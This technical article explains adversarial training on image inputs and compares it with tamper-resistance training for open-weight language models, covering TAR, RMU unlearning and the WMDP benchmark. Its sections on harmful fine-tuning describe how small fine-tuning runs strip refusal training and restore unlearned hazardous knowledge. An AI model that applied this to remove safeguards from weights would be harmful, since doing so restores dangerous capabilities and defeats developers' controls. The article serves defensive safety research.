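# What adversarial training on inputs teaches about making model weights resistant to tampering

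## What are the two kinds of adversarial training?

In adversarial training, a developer repeatedly attacks a machine-learning model during training and adjusts it until the attack does less damage. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where the attacker alters the input image. Newer work applies it to language models whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine the model's behavior. In this case, the attacker alters the weights themselves.

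Input-space adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has altered to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Tamper-resistance training means training a model so that a safeguard, such as refusing dangerous requests, still works after someone attacks its weights.

### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added faint noise to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labeled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The noise changed each value in the image by only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person can't see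 the difference between the two pictures.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why a small amount of noise can have a large effect. Suppose part of a model computes w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w is a list of weights. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the sum by w·η. If no entry of η may be larger than ε, the sum increases most when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching weight. The increase is then ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed ε, this effect grows with the number of pixel values, and a photograph has a great many. Neural networks are not linear as a whole, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same method to work.

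The argument leads directly to an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step, so the attack needs only one gradient computation. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that fools a model.

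Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. The attacker starts from a random point near the original image, takes a step of size α, computes a new gradient at the point reached, and steps again:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

The symbol Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection moves it back to the limit. The set of all changes no larger than ε is called the perturbation ball. Both formulas measure a change by its largest effect on any single pixel, so the "ball" is a box around the image. FGSM takes one step, assuming that the loss rises in a straight line all the way to the edge of the box, while PGD recomputes the gradient at each step so that it can follow the loss as it curves.

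Because of such attacks, a classifier needs two scores: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The two can differ greatly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its clean accuracy was 99.2%, but its accuracy under FGSM with a fairly large ε was 6.4%.

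Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the obvious remedy of training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Half of their training loss came from clean digits and half from FGSM versions of the same digits, recomputed as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. A control network trained on random noise of the same size still got 86.2% of the FGSM examples wrong. Random noise mostly cancels out in the weighted sum, so training on it does almost nothing to prepare the network for a perturbation whose every entry pushes that sum in the same direction.

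Mądry and colleagues put the method into its general form, borrowing from robust optimization, a branch of statistics and operations research that goes back to Abraham Wald's work around 1940:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a given input x, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ within the ball can produce, and the attacker tries to find that change. The formula averages this loss over the data, and the outer minimum means that the defender looks for weights that make the average as low as possible. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender runs an attack such as PGD on each batch of training images and updates the weights on the perturbed images.

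On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, training of this kind gave a network with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD with 20 steps. Ordinary training had reached 95.2% on clean images with a wide network, so the robustness came with lower clean accuracy. A robust accuracy means little unless we know which attack was used, since the same network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under PGD with seven steps.

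### Open weights and harmful fine-tuning

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run and change. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) lists lower costs for users and academic research on safety among the benefits. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) points out that the company loses these controls once the weights are public. The only safeguards left are those the developer has built into the weights, which an attacker can change.

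The usual built-in safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This safeguard is fragile under fine-tuning, the ordinary practice of training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a handful of harmful examples. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to make a model safe, but this handful largely removed the refusals, including for kinds of request that the examples did not contain. Harmful fine-tuning is further training by an attacker to restore knowledge or behavior that a safeguard suppressed.

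Safeguards can also weaken when no one intends it. When the same researchers fine-tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets of instructions and answers, the safeguards weakened, though less. They offered two possible causes. Neural networks tend to lose earlier training when they receive new training, which is called catastrophic forgetting, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Tampering is also not limited to fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for how well safeguards resist tampering, includes attacks that work directly on a model's internal representations.

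A second safeguard, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model so that a successful attack has nothing to release. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline requests for it. Unlearning needs two bodies of text, a forget set that represents what the model should lose and a retain set that represents what it should keep.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided both a test and a method. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, and a working safeguard should lower accuracy to about that level. Because publishing questions on real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, the question writers chose facts that are precursors to that knowledge, closely related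 to it or components of it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive.

Li and colleagues, who developed WMDP, privately tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these questions was close to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which gives some support for using the public questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They argued that a low score probably means a model lacks the knowledge for misuse, but that a high score does not make it dangerous, since building a weapon also takes reasoning through many steps. They also warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety. A 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues lends some support to this warning, reporting that WMDP accuracy can sometimes be unrelated to whether a model has lost the knowledge in question. The benchmark is still in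 use, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, an unlearning paper from November 2026, takes its forget set from the WMDP corpora.

For what the model should keep, researchers mostly use MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 tasks across many fields of knowledge.

Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), has a loss with two terms. The first pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set toward a random direction, which scrambles the processing of hazardous text. The second penalizes changes in the activations on the retain set. For biosecurity, the forget set consisted of the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on. The retain set was Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The researchers had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but these were so similar to the forget set that training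 on them risked reteaching the unlearned material.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, RMU cut accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while average accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU was not meant to affect MMLU's introductory virology questions, but accuracy on them fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

Li and colleagues state that they designed RMU for models that stay on a company's servers. They also tested what would happen with open weights by fine-tuning another small model on the cybersecurity forget set after unlearning, and its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues later measured the same weakness on a larger scale. After they applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model, its biosecurity accuracy was 31.2%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, accuracy rose to an average of 64.9%, not far below the undefended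 model's 70.5%.

### What a tamper-resistant safeguard must do

Tamirisa and colleagues describe the contest as two moves. The defender adds a safeguard and releases the model. The attacker, who has full access to the weights, then changes them, and the defender cannot respond. A good safeguard must therefore leave the model useful at release and keep it safe after the attack. Safety alone would be trivial to achieve, because a defender could overwrite the weights with random noise. That would leave an attacker nothing to recover, but it would also make the model useless.

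The problem is solvable only if the attacker's resources are also limited, because someone with enough computing power to train a language model from scratch does not need to break anyone's safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who uses far less computing power than the original training did. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues compares such limits to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues also distinguish between two goals. The easier one is to keep ordinary users from weakening a safeguard by accident. The harder one, which tamper-resistance training pursues, is to stop any adversary who sets out to remove it.

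In the notation of the input-space objective, with the attack now acting on θ, the defender's problem reads:

min over θ of { [ max over a in A of L_safe(a(θ); forget set) ] + λ · L_use(θ; retain set) }

A is the set of attacks that the defender wants to withstand. An attack a takes the released weights θ and returns altered weights, a(θ) = θ + δ, so δ is now added to the model's weights instead of to an image. L_safe is low when the safeguard works, which for unlearning means that the attacked model does no better than random guessing on the hazardous subject. L_use is low when the model handles ordinary text well. It is computed on the released weights θ, not on a(θ), because only the released model has to be useful. λ sets how much usefulness counts relative to safety.

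TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, uses a variant of this formula that replaces the maximum with an average over attacks sampled from a training collection. Each round of training begins with an inner loop, in which the defender simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. In the outer loop, the defender updates the original weights according to how the model behaves after that attack.

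The most important score is post-attack accuracy, meaning accuracy on the restricted knowledge after fine-tuning. Unlike with robust accuracy, a lower score means a stronger safeguard. In Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity tests, TAR kept post-attack accuracy to an average of 35.2%, compared with 28.1% before the attacks. Accuracy on the MMLU subjects that the model was supposed to retain fell from 67.3% without a defense to 54.7% with TAR, a far larger drop than with RMU. When Qi and colleagues retested TAR, small changes to the evaluation made the defense much less effective.

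| | Input-space adversarial training | Tamper-resistance training |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker perturbs | The input x, anew for each input | The weights θ, once for all later uses |
| Who moves when | The defender fixes the weights; the attacker then alters inputs | The defender releases the weights; the attacker then alters them |
| What bounds the attacker | The radius ε of the perturbation ball | An attack budget: steps, data and compute |
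| What counts as success | High robust accuracy, with clean accuracy still high | Low post-attack accuracy on the forget subject, with high accuracy on the retain subjects before the attack |

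## Are the two min-max problems the same problem?

As written, the two objectives differ mainly in where the perturbation δ goes. In practice, TAR changes the weight-space objective by averaging over attacks instead of taking a maximum, and by giving the attacker and the defender different losses. Its attack is also an optimizer run that starts from the weights the defender is adjusting. This dependence matters most, because the theorem that justifies ignoring it in input-space training does not cover fine-tuning.

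### TAR step by step

Tamirisa and colleagues first give the model an ordinary safeguard with no particular resistance to tampering. For hazardous knowledge, they use their own method, Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and trains the model until its internal activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text accurate.

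Then the training loop starts. For the knowledge safeguards it has 750 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. The defender draws an attack from the training collection and fine-tunes the model with it for K steps. In the main experiments K is 64.
2. At several points along that run, the defender computes a tamper-resistance loss on a batch of hazardous text that the attack did not train on, and takes the gradient at the attacked weights.
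3. The defender averages these gradients into a single one, g_TR.
4. Back at the original weights θ, the defender computes a retain loss on ordinary text and its gradient, g_retain.
5. The defender updates the original weights, θ ← θ − η(λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain), and discards the attacked ones. Here η is the step size and the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

The retain loss combines the usual next-token prediction error with the squared distance between the model's activations on ordinary text and those the safeguarded model had before the loop began.

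The initial safeguard is necessary because the tamper-resistance loss is computed only on attacked weights, so it does not stop the released model from answering hazardous questions before an attack. When the researchers left out the initial safeguard, biosecurity accuracy before any attack was 47.3%, compared with 28.1% for the full method. Post-attack accuracy was nearly the same for both, and the version without the safeguard scored higher before an attack than after one.

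Simulating many separate attacks for each update would take too much compute with billions of weights, so the researchers run one attack and treat each of its intermediate checkpoints as the end of a shorter attack. They may use the checkpoint from every fourth step, for example. These shorter attacks are not independent, since each one continues the one before.

The defender's other shortcut is to compute the gradient at the attacked weights θ′ but apply it to the original weights θ. This treats the change δ = θ′ − θ as a constant, although the attack would produce a different δ from a different starting point. Tamirisa and colleagues took this approximation from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. TAR uses the same method to look for starting weights from which the attacker makes poor progress.

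### An average instead of a maximum

Mądry and colleagues point out that in input-space training, if the inner maximum is small, the loss is small for every perturbation in the ball, so no allowed attack fools the network. A small average doesn't guarantee this, and a real attacker needs only one attack that works. If nine simulated attacks leave the defender with a loss of 0.1 each and a tenth leaves a loss of 5, the average is 0.59 and the maximum is 5.

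Defenders have a practical reason to average over attacks instead of training against the worst one. PGD can search for a bad perturbation because the ball is continuous and the gradient points toward worse ones. When fine-tuning attacks differ in their data, no gradient leads from one attack to a worse one. The defender could run every attack in the collection and train against the most damaging one, but would have to repeat all the runs at every update. Tamirisa and colleagues did some of the maximizing by hand, adding attacks to the collection when they broke an earlier version of TAR.

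### Different losses for attacker and defender

With images, both players share one loss, so the game is zero-sum: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

TAR's attacker minimizes cross-entropy on hazardous text. For each token this is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A zero-sum defender would try to maximize the same cross-entropy after the attack, as an earlier method did. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge, because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and that the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack.

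Their defender maximizes entropy instead. Entropy, −Σ p log p summed over all possible next tokens, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. For a vocabulary of V tokens, its maximum is log V, which the model reaches when it gives every token probability 1/V. Cross-entropy is then also log V, whichever token is correct, or about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. So a defender who keeps entropy at its maximum also keeps the attacker's loss high, without having to maximize a quantity that has no upper bound.

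For refusals, the outer loss is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers. The defender then computes this loss on the attacked model, using pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The loss is low if the model still favors the refusal.

With separate losses for the two players, the problem becomes a bilevel one, in which one optimization problem sits inside another:

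min over θ of F(θ, δ(θ)), where δ(θ) minimizes G(θ, δ)

F is the defender's loss and G is the attacker's. A min-max problem is the special case of a bilevel problem where G = −F. Even the bilevel form slightly overstates what TAR does, because TAR's attacker stops after K steps, usually before reaching the minimum of G.

### Danskin's theorem

PGD is also an optimizer run, and the perturbation it finds also depends on θ. If the defender changes the weights slightly, the attack ends at a slightly different image. By the chain rule, the full gradient of the defender's loss has two terms:

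dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂F/∂δ

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the perturbation stays fixed. The second is the effect of the resulting change in the perturbation, and computing it exactly requires differentiating through every step of the attack. Input-space adversarial training drops the second term and treats the perturbed image like any other training image.

The justification is a theorem from J. M. Danskin's 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation. Let S be the set of allowed perturbations, let g(θ, δ) be the loss, and define

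φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Suppose that S is compact (for a perturbation ball, closed and bounded) and does not depend on θ, and that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The defender can hold the worst perturbation fixed and still get the exact gradient of the worst-case loss, because the second term of the chain rule vanishes at a maximum. If δ* lies inside the ball, ∂g/∂δ is zero there. If δ* lies on the edge, the loss may still rise toward the outside, but the perturbation can only move along the edge, where a small move doesn't change the loss to first order.

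Real networks do not meet these conditions, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. The first is that common network components such as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, have a kink where no gradient exists. They argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. The second, more serious gap is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point. In that case, they suggest, one can apply the theorem to a smaller region where it is the highest, so that training at least makes progress against the adversarial example PGD found.

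They also had evidence that the gap is small in practice. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, but that the training still seems to work, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

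A bad solution to the inner problem can still give the wrong gradient. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one weight, θ, where the inner problem is to maximize max(θx, 0)² over x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, and the gradient with respect to θ is 2, so the defender should lower θ. But the slope in x is zero at x = 0, so an attack can stop there. The defender then gets a gradient of zero, and training stalls even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

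Even a perfect attack can mislead the defender if several perturbations tie for the maximum. A corollary in Mądry and colleagues' paper states that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. The corollary's proof shows that stepping along the gradient raises the loss, but when perturbations tie, this does not imply that stepping the other way lowers it, as the proof assumes.

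Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their gradients for a model with two weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 2). A small step in the direction (−1, 0) lowers the loss under the first perturbation and raises it under the second by the same amount, so the worst-case loss rises. A small step along (−0.5, −1) lowers both losses.

Latorre and colleagues built a training method that looks for such common directions. It gained robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling activations. The researchers write that current theory can't explain why.

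Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) later tested Latorre and colleagues' method on language models trained to classify film reviews, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Under one word-substitution attack, the method kept 61.1% accuracy, compared with 20.4% for ordinary training. But ordinary training reached 53.0% when the researchers added only the method's rescaling of gradients to a standard length. This rescaling made the models almost 100% confident in every answer, which left the attacks with no useful signal to follow. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the researchers corrected this overconfidence.

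Training may also never converge when attacker and defender take turns giving their exact best response. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this, even for a linear classifier, in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The game they studied nevertheless has a single equilibrium, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

So the theorem is an idealization that roughly fits practice for images but fits TAR much less well. TAR's attacker and defender use different losses, so the attack does not end at a maximum of the defender's loss. The theorem also needs a fixed set of perturbations, but the set of weights an attacker can reach in K steps changes whenever θ changes.

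### A model with one weight

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and its loss on hazardous text is (a/2)(θ − c)². The model has fully recovered the hazardous knowledge at θ = c, and the curvature a sets how steeply the loss rises as θ moves away from c. To isolate the effect of the attack's path, let the game be zero-sum, so that the attacker lowers this loss and the defender wants it to be high after the attack. Let θ start above c.

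In the first case, the attacker can choose any δ in a ball of radius ρ, where ρ is smaller than the distance θ − c. The best attack moves the weight toward c by the full ρ, so δ = −ρ and the loss after the attack is (a/2)(θ − ρ − c)². Its derivative with respect to θ is a(θ − ρ − c). A defender who holds δ fixed at −ρ gets the same derivative, because a small change in θ does not change the best δ. If the defender moves the weight one unit further from c, the weight after the attack is also one unit further from c.

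If the attacker takes K steps of gradient descent with step size s, each step multiplies the distance to c by (1 − sa), so the fraction left after K steps is r = (1 − sa)ᴷ. For example, if sa is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance and r = 0.9ᴷ. The loss after the attack is (a/2) · r² · (θ − c)², so its true derivative with respect to θ is a · r² · (θ − c). A defender who doesn't differentiate through the attacker's steps uses the derivative at the attacked weight, a · r · (θ − c), which is too large by a factor of 1/r.

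| Attack steps | Share of the distance to c that remains | Factor by which ignoring the path overstates the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| 32 | 0.034 | 29 |
| 64 | 0.0012 | about 850 |

The gradient still has the right sign, so with one weight the defender could correct the error by taking smaller steps. With several weights, the error also changes the direction of the update. If a second, flatter weight starts equally far from its own target but has a curvature 100 times smaller, the attack hardly moves it in 64 steps, and ignoring the path overstates its gradient by only 7%. The entry for the first, steeper weight is about 1/6,300 of the entry for the flatter one in the true gradient, but about 1/8 in the gradient that ignores the path. The defender therefore spends effort changing the steeper weight, where the attacker will undo almost all of the change.

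TAR's use of checkpoints reduces the error from ignoring the path. If the defender averages over every fourth step of the 64-step run, ignoring the path overstates the one-weight gradient by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 850 at the last checkpoint alone. The error is smaller because the early checkpoints dominate the average. In the true averaged gradient, 57% comes from the checkpoint at step 4 and almost nothing from the last one, so this kind of average mostly rewards resistance to very short attacks.

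Real losses are not parabolas, and TAR's outer loss is an entropy, so these factors are not estimates for a language model. Tamirisa and colleagues' results show that the approximate gradient carries some useful signal, since their initial safeguard alone had a post-attack accuracy of 61.6% and the training loop brought it down to 35.2%. For a full-size model attacked by plain gradient descent, the factor r becomes a product of matrices:

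dθ′/dθ = (I − sHₖ₋₁) ⋯ (I − sH₁)(I − sH₀)

Here k is the number of attack steps, I is the identity matrix, and each H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at one step. The product measures how much of a small change to the released weights remains after the attack, and in which directions. This is close to what a defender most wants to know, but TAR replaces the whole product with I.

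Researchers have included the missing term when working on smaller problems. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) treats the defender as a leader who moves first and knows how the attacker will respond. Its method differentiates through all the steps of the attack on the input, so the gradient includes the attacker's response. Tamirisa and colleagues thought the same calculation might be infeasible for fine-tuning attacks on a language model.

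*Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) avoids this by approximating the outer gradient while treating the inner run as a black box, with no access to the attacker's loss or its derivatives. In image experiments, the method had the highest clean accuracy of the four compared. Its robust accuracy was similar to that of an existing bilevel method and higher than that of two methods without bilevel modeling. The method also worked when fine-tuning a language model with about a billion weights, but there the outer problem was to choose how much each training example should count. In tamper-resistance training, the outer problem has one unknown for every model weight.

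Another option is to assume a different attacker during training. Sharpness-aware unlearning trains against the worst small change to the weights within a ball. This restores the fixed set that Danskin's theorem needs, but an attacker who fine-tunes a model has no reason to stay inside the ball.

### Is input-space training really zero-sum?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that input-space training should have had separate losses too, so their use in tamper-resistance training may not be a flaw.

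With images, both players care about the classification error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error has no useful gradient because it jumps between these two values, so researchers use cross-entropy instead. This substitution is sound for the defender because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it also lowers the maximum possible error. But the attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that the error itself rises.

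Robey and colleagues give an example in which an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks a perturbation that leaves the model's label correct over one that makes it wrong. There are ten classes, and the first is correct. One perturbation leaves the model with a probability of 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on the second and 0.10 on each of the others. The model still gives the right label, and the cross-entropy is 2.2. Another perturbation leaves 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on the second. The model now gives the wrong label, but the cross-entropy is only 0.7.

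Robey and colleagues fix this by having the attacker maximize the margin. The margin is the model's score for a wrong class minus its score for the correct class, so it is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher. Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), maximizes the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest one. They prove that if the largest margin in the ball is not positive, the ball contains no adversarial example. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy, but on the images that BETA finds.

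As an attack, BETA nearly matched AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's, even though it used 30 steps and a single start where AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

Its main benefit as a training method came late in training. Under PGD training, robust accuracy on test images tends to peak and then decline while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues trained the same medium-sized network with each method and compared the best and last checkpoints from each run. APGD, in the last column, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step sizes automatically.

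| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint | Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD, best and last | Robust accuracy under APGD, best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 45.9%, 39.5% | 44.4%, 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 45.2%, 45.0% | 44.3%, 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7% | 49.2%, 48.7% | 45.3%, 45.3% |

With ten steps, the two methods' best checkpoints are about equally robust, and the methods differ in how much robustness declines afterward. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of using the wrong loss for the attacker. The results fit this explanation but do not isolate it, because BETA changes the number of attacks as well as their goal. It runs one attack for each wrong class, which on CIFAR-10 means nine attacks per image where PGD runs one. The size of the benefit also depends on which attack is used to test the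 networks. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network lost less than two points between its best and last checkpoints.

Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, reached a related formulation from theory. Their attacker maximizes a lower bound on the classification error, which they get by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. This let them prove that the PGD attack converges. They could also bound the number of training steps needed, though only for two-layer networks and linearly separable data.

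### Which loss should each side have when the weights are attacked?

Robey and colleagues' argument applies to weights with the roles reversed. Someone who fine-tunes a model on hazardous text wants to reduce its error on that subject, and minimizing cross-entropy lowers an upper bound on that error. TAR's simulated attacker therefore already uses a suitable loss, the same one real attackers are likely to use.

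Now the defender is the one who wants the error to be high, and needs a loss that guarantees it. High entropy does not quite guarantee high error. Suppose a model answering a question with four options gives the correct one a probability of 0.26 and splits the rest evenly. Its entropy is more than 99.9% of the maximum, yet it picks the right answer. The same near-uniform pattern that misled the attacker in Robey and colleagues' example would mislead the defender here.

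Raina and colleagues produced this situation in a real classifier by dividing its scores by a large constant, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order. Its average confidence between two labels fell to 50.00007%, but its accuracy stayed at 89.0%. An attacker who has the weights can undo the flattening by multiplying the scores back up.

Tamirisa and colleagues judged their safeguard by post-attack accuracy rather than entropy. A training run can almost fully minimize the entropy loss without removing the answers from the model, so a low outer-loop loss is not evidence that the safeguard works.

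A margin loss for the defender would close that gap, since it would reward the attacked model for preferring a wrong answer to the right one. But it would create a problem for unlearning that image classifiers don't face. A model that reliably avoids the correct answer must still be able to recognize it, so an attacker could infer the answer from what the model avoids. Exactly uniform predictions would reveal nothing, which is a good reason to aim for high entropy even though high entropy guarantees less about the score.

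## Does training against small weight changes resist fine-tuning?

The most direct way to apply adversarial training on inputs to weights is to center the perturbation ball on the weights instead of on an image. The defender finds the most damaging weight change inside the ball and trains the safeguard to withstand it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia et al., 2025) applies this method to unlearning. The defense slowed relearning attacks, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model on a few texts to restore unlearned knowledge, but did not stop them. Even the slowdown is surprising, because a single step of ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights far outside the ball.

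### A one-step attack on the weights

The defender's problem is:

min over θ of { [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) ] + λ · L_retain(θ) }

L_forget is low when the model has forgotten the hazardous text, and L_retain is low when it handles ordinary text well. ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, so this ball is round. This game is zero-sum, unlike TAR's.

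The inner problem has the same form as the one in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues developed to help models perform well on new data. SAM is designed to avoid "sharp" solutions, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot.

To find the worst δ, Fan and colleagues treat the loss as a straight line within the ball. If g is the gradient of L_forget at θ, then

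L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + δ·g

The product δ·g is largest when δ points the same way as g and has the full length ρ:

δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the weight-space counterpart of FGSM. It follows the gradient rather than its sign because the weight change is bounded in L2 norm, whereas FGSM bounds the input change in L∞ norm.

Putting this δ back into the loss gives

L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + ρ‖g‖₂

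The defender minimizes the forget loss plus a penalty on the size of its gradient. A small gradient means the loss surface is flat around the released weights, so a small change to them in any direction does little to undo the forgetting.

Differentiating the penalty directly would require H, the matrix of second derivatives, so the algorithm instead computes the gradient at θ + δ and applies it to θ. To first order, that gradient equals g + ρHg/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient of the penalized loss. The error is only of order ρ² because δ approximately maximizes the same loss over a fixed ball, as Danskin's theorem requires. TAR uses the same approximation over a run of 64 steps, where it can be very inaccurate. Each update needs one more gradient computation than plain unlearning.

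For the forget loss, Fan and colleagues mainly use negative preference optimization (NPO), a variant of DPO that trains only on rejected answers, here the hazardous text. NPO's loss rises with the probability the model gives this text, so for a single text, the worst-case step points in the same direction as an ordinary fine-tuning step on it.

However, a flat NPO loss doesn't guarantee that an attacker faces a flat loss. The NPO gradient is the gradient of the text's log-probability times a factor that approaches zero as the text becomes much less likely than it was under the original model. The cross-entropy gradient lacks this factor, so an attacker who minimizes cross-entropy may still find a large gradient. Fan and colleagues' plot of the cross-entropy around the unlearned weights looks smoother with SAM, but it covers only two random directions, while an attacker follows the gradient.

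### Weight perturbation in image classifiers

Researchers earlier perturbed weights to make image classifiers more robust to attacks on inputs. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a network that reached 84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% on test images. To narrow this gap, the researchers added a second attack to each training step. After perturbing the images with PGD, they shifted the weights in the direction that raised the loss on the whole batch, computed the update at the shifted weights, and undid the shift.

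This raised the best robust accuracy on test images from 52.8% to 55.4% and added about 8% to the training time. The gain was larger at the end of training, when robust overfitting lowers accuracy most. In a run with a somewhat larger radius, the last checkpoint improved from 44.4% to 54.7%. Robust accuracy also improved under AutoAttack, rising from 52.6% to 54.0% for a larger network.

The researchers reasoned that PGD finds a separate perturbation for each image, while a weight change affects all images at once, as fine-tuning does. But nobody attacked the weights in the image experiments. The weight change was only a training aid, so it did not have to match anything a real attacker would do.

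Some of the design findings still matter for tamper resistance. Finding the worst-case weight change in one step worked about as well as using ten, although one-step attacks on inputs can make adversarial training fail suddenly. Random weight changes hardly improved robust accuracy, and they had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as a worst-case change 0.5% of that size.

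The researchers also set the radius as a fraction of each layer's norm. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, so an absolute distance between two sets of weights has no fixed meaning. Fan and colleagues nevertheless use one absolute radius.

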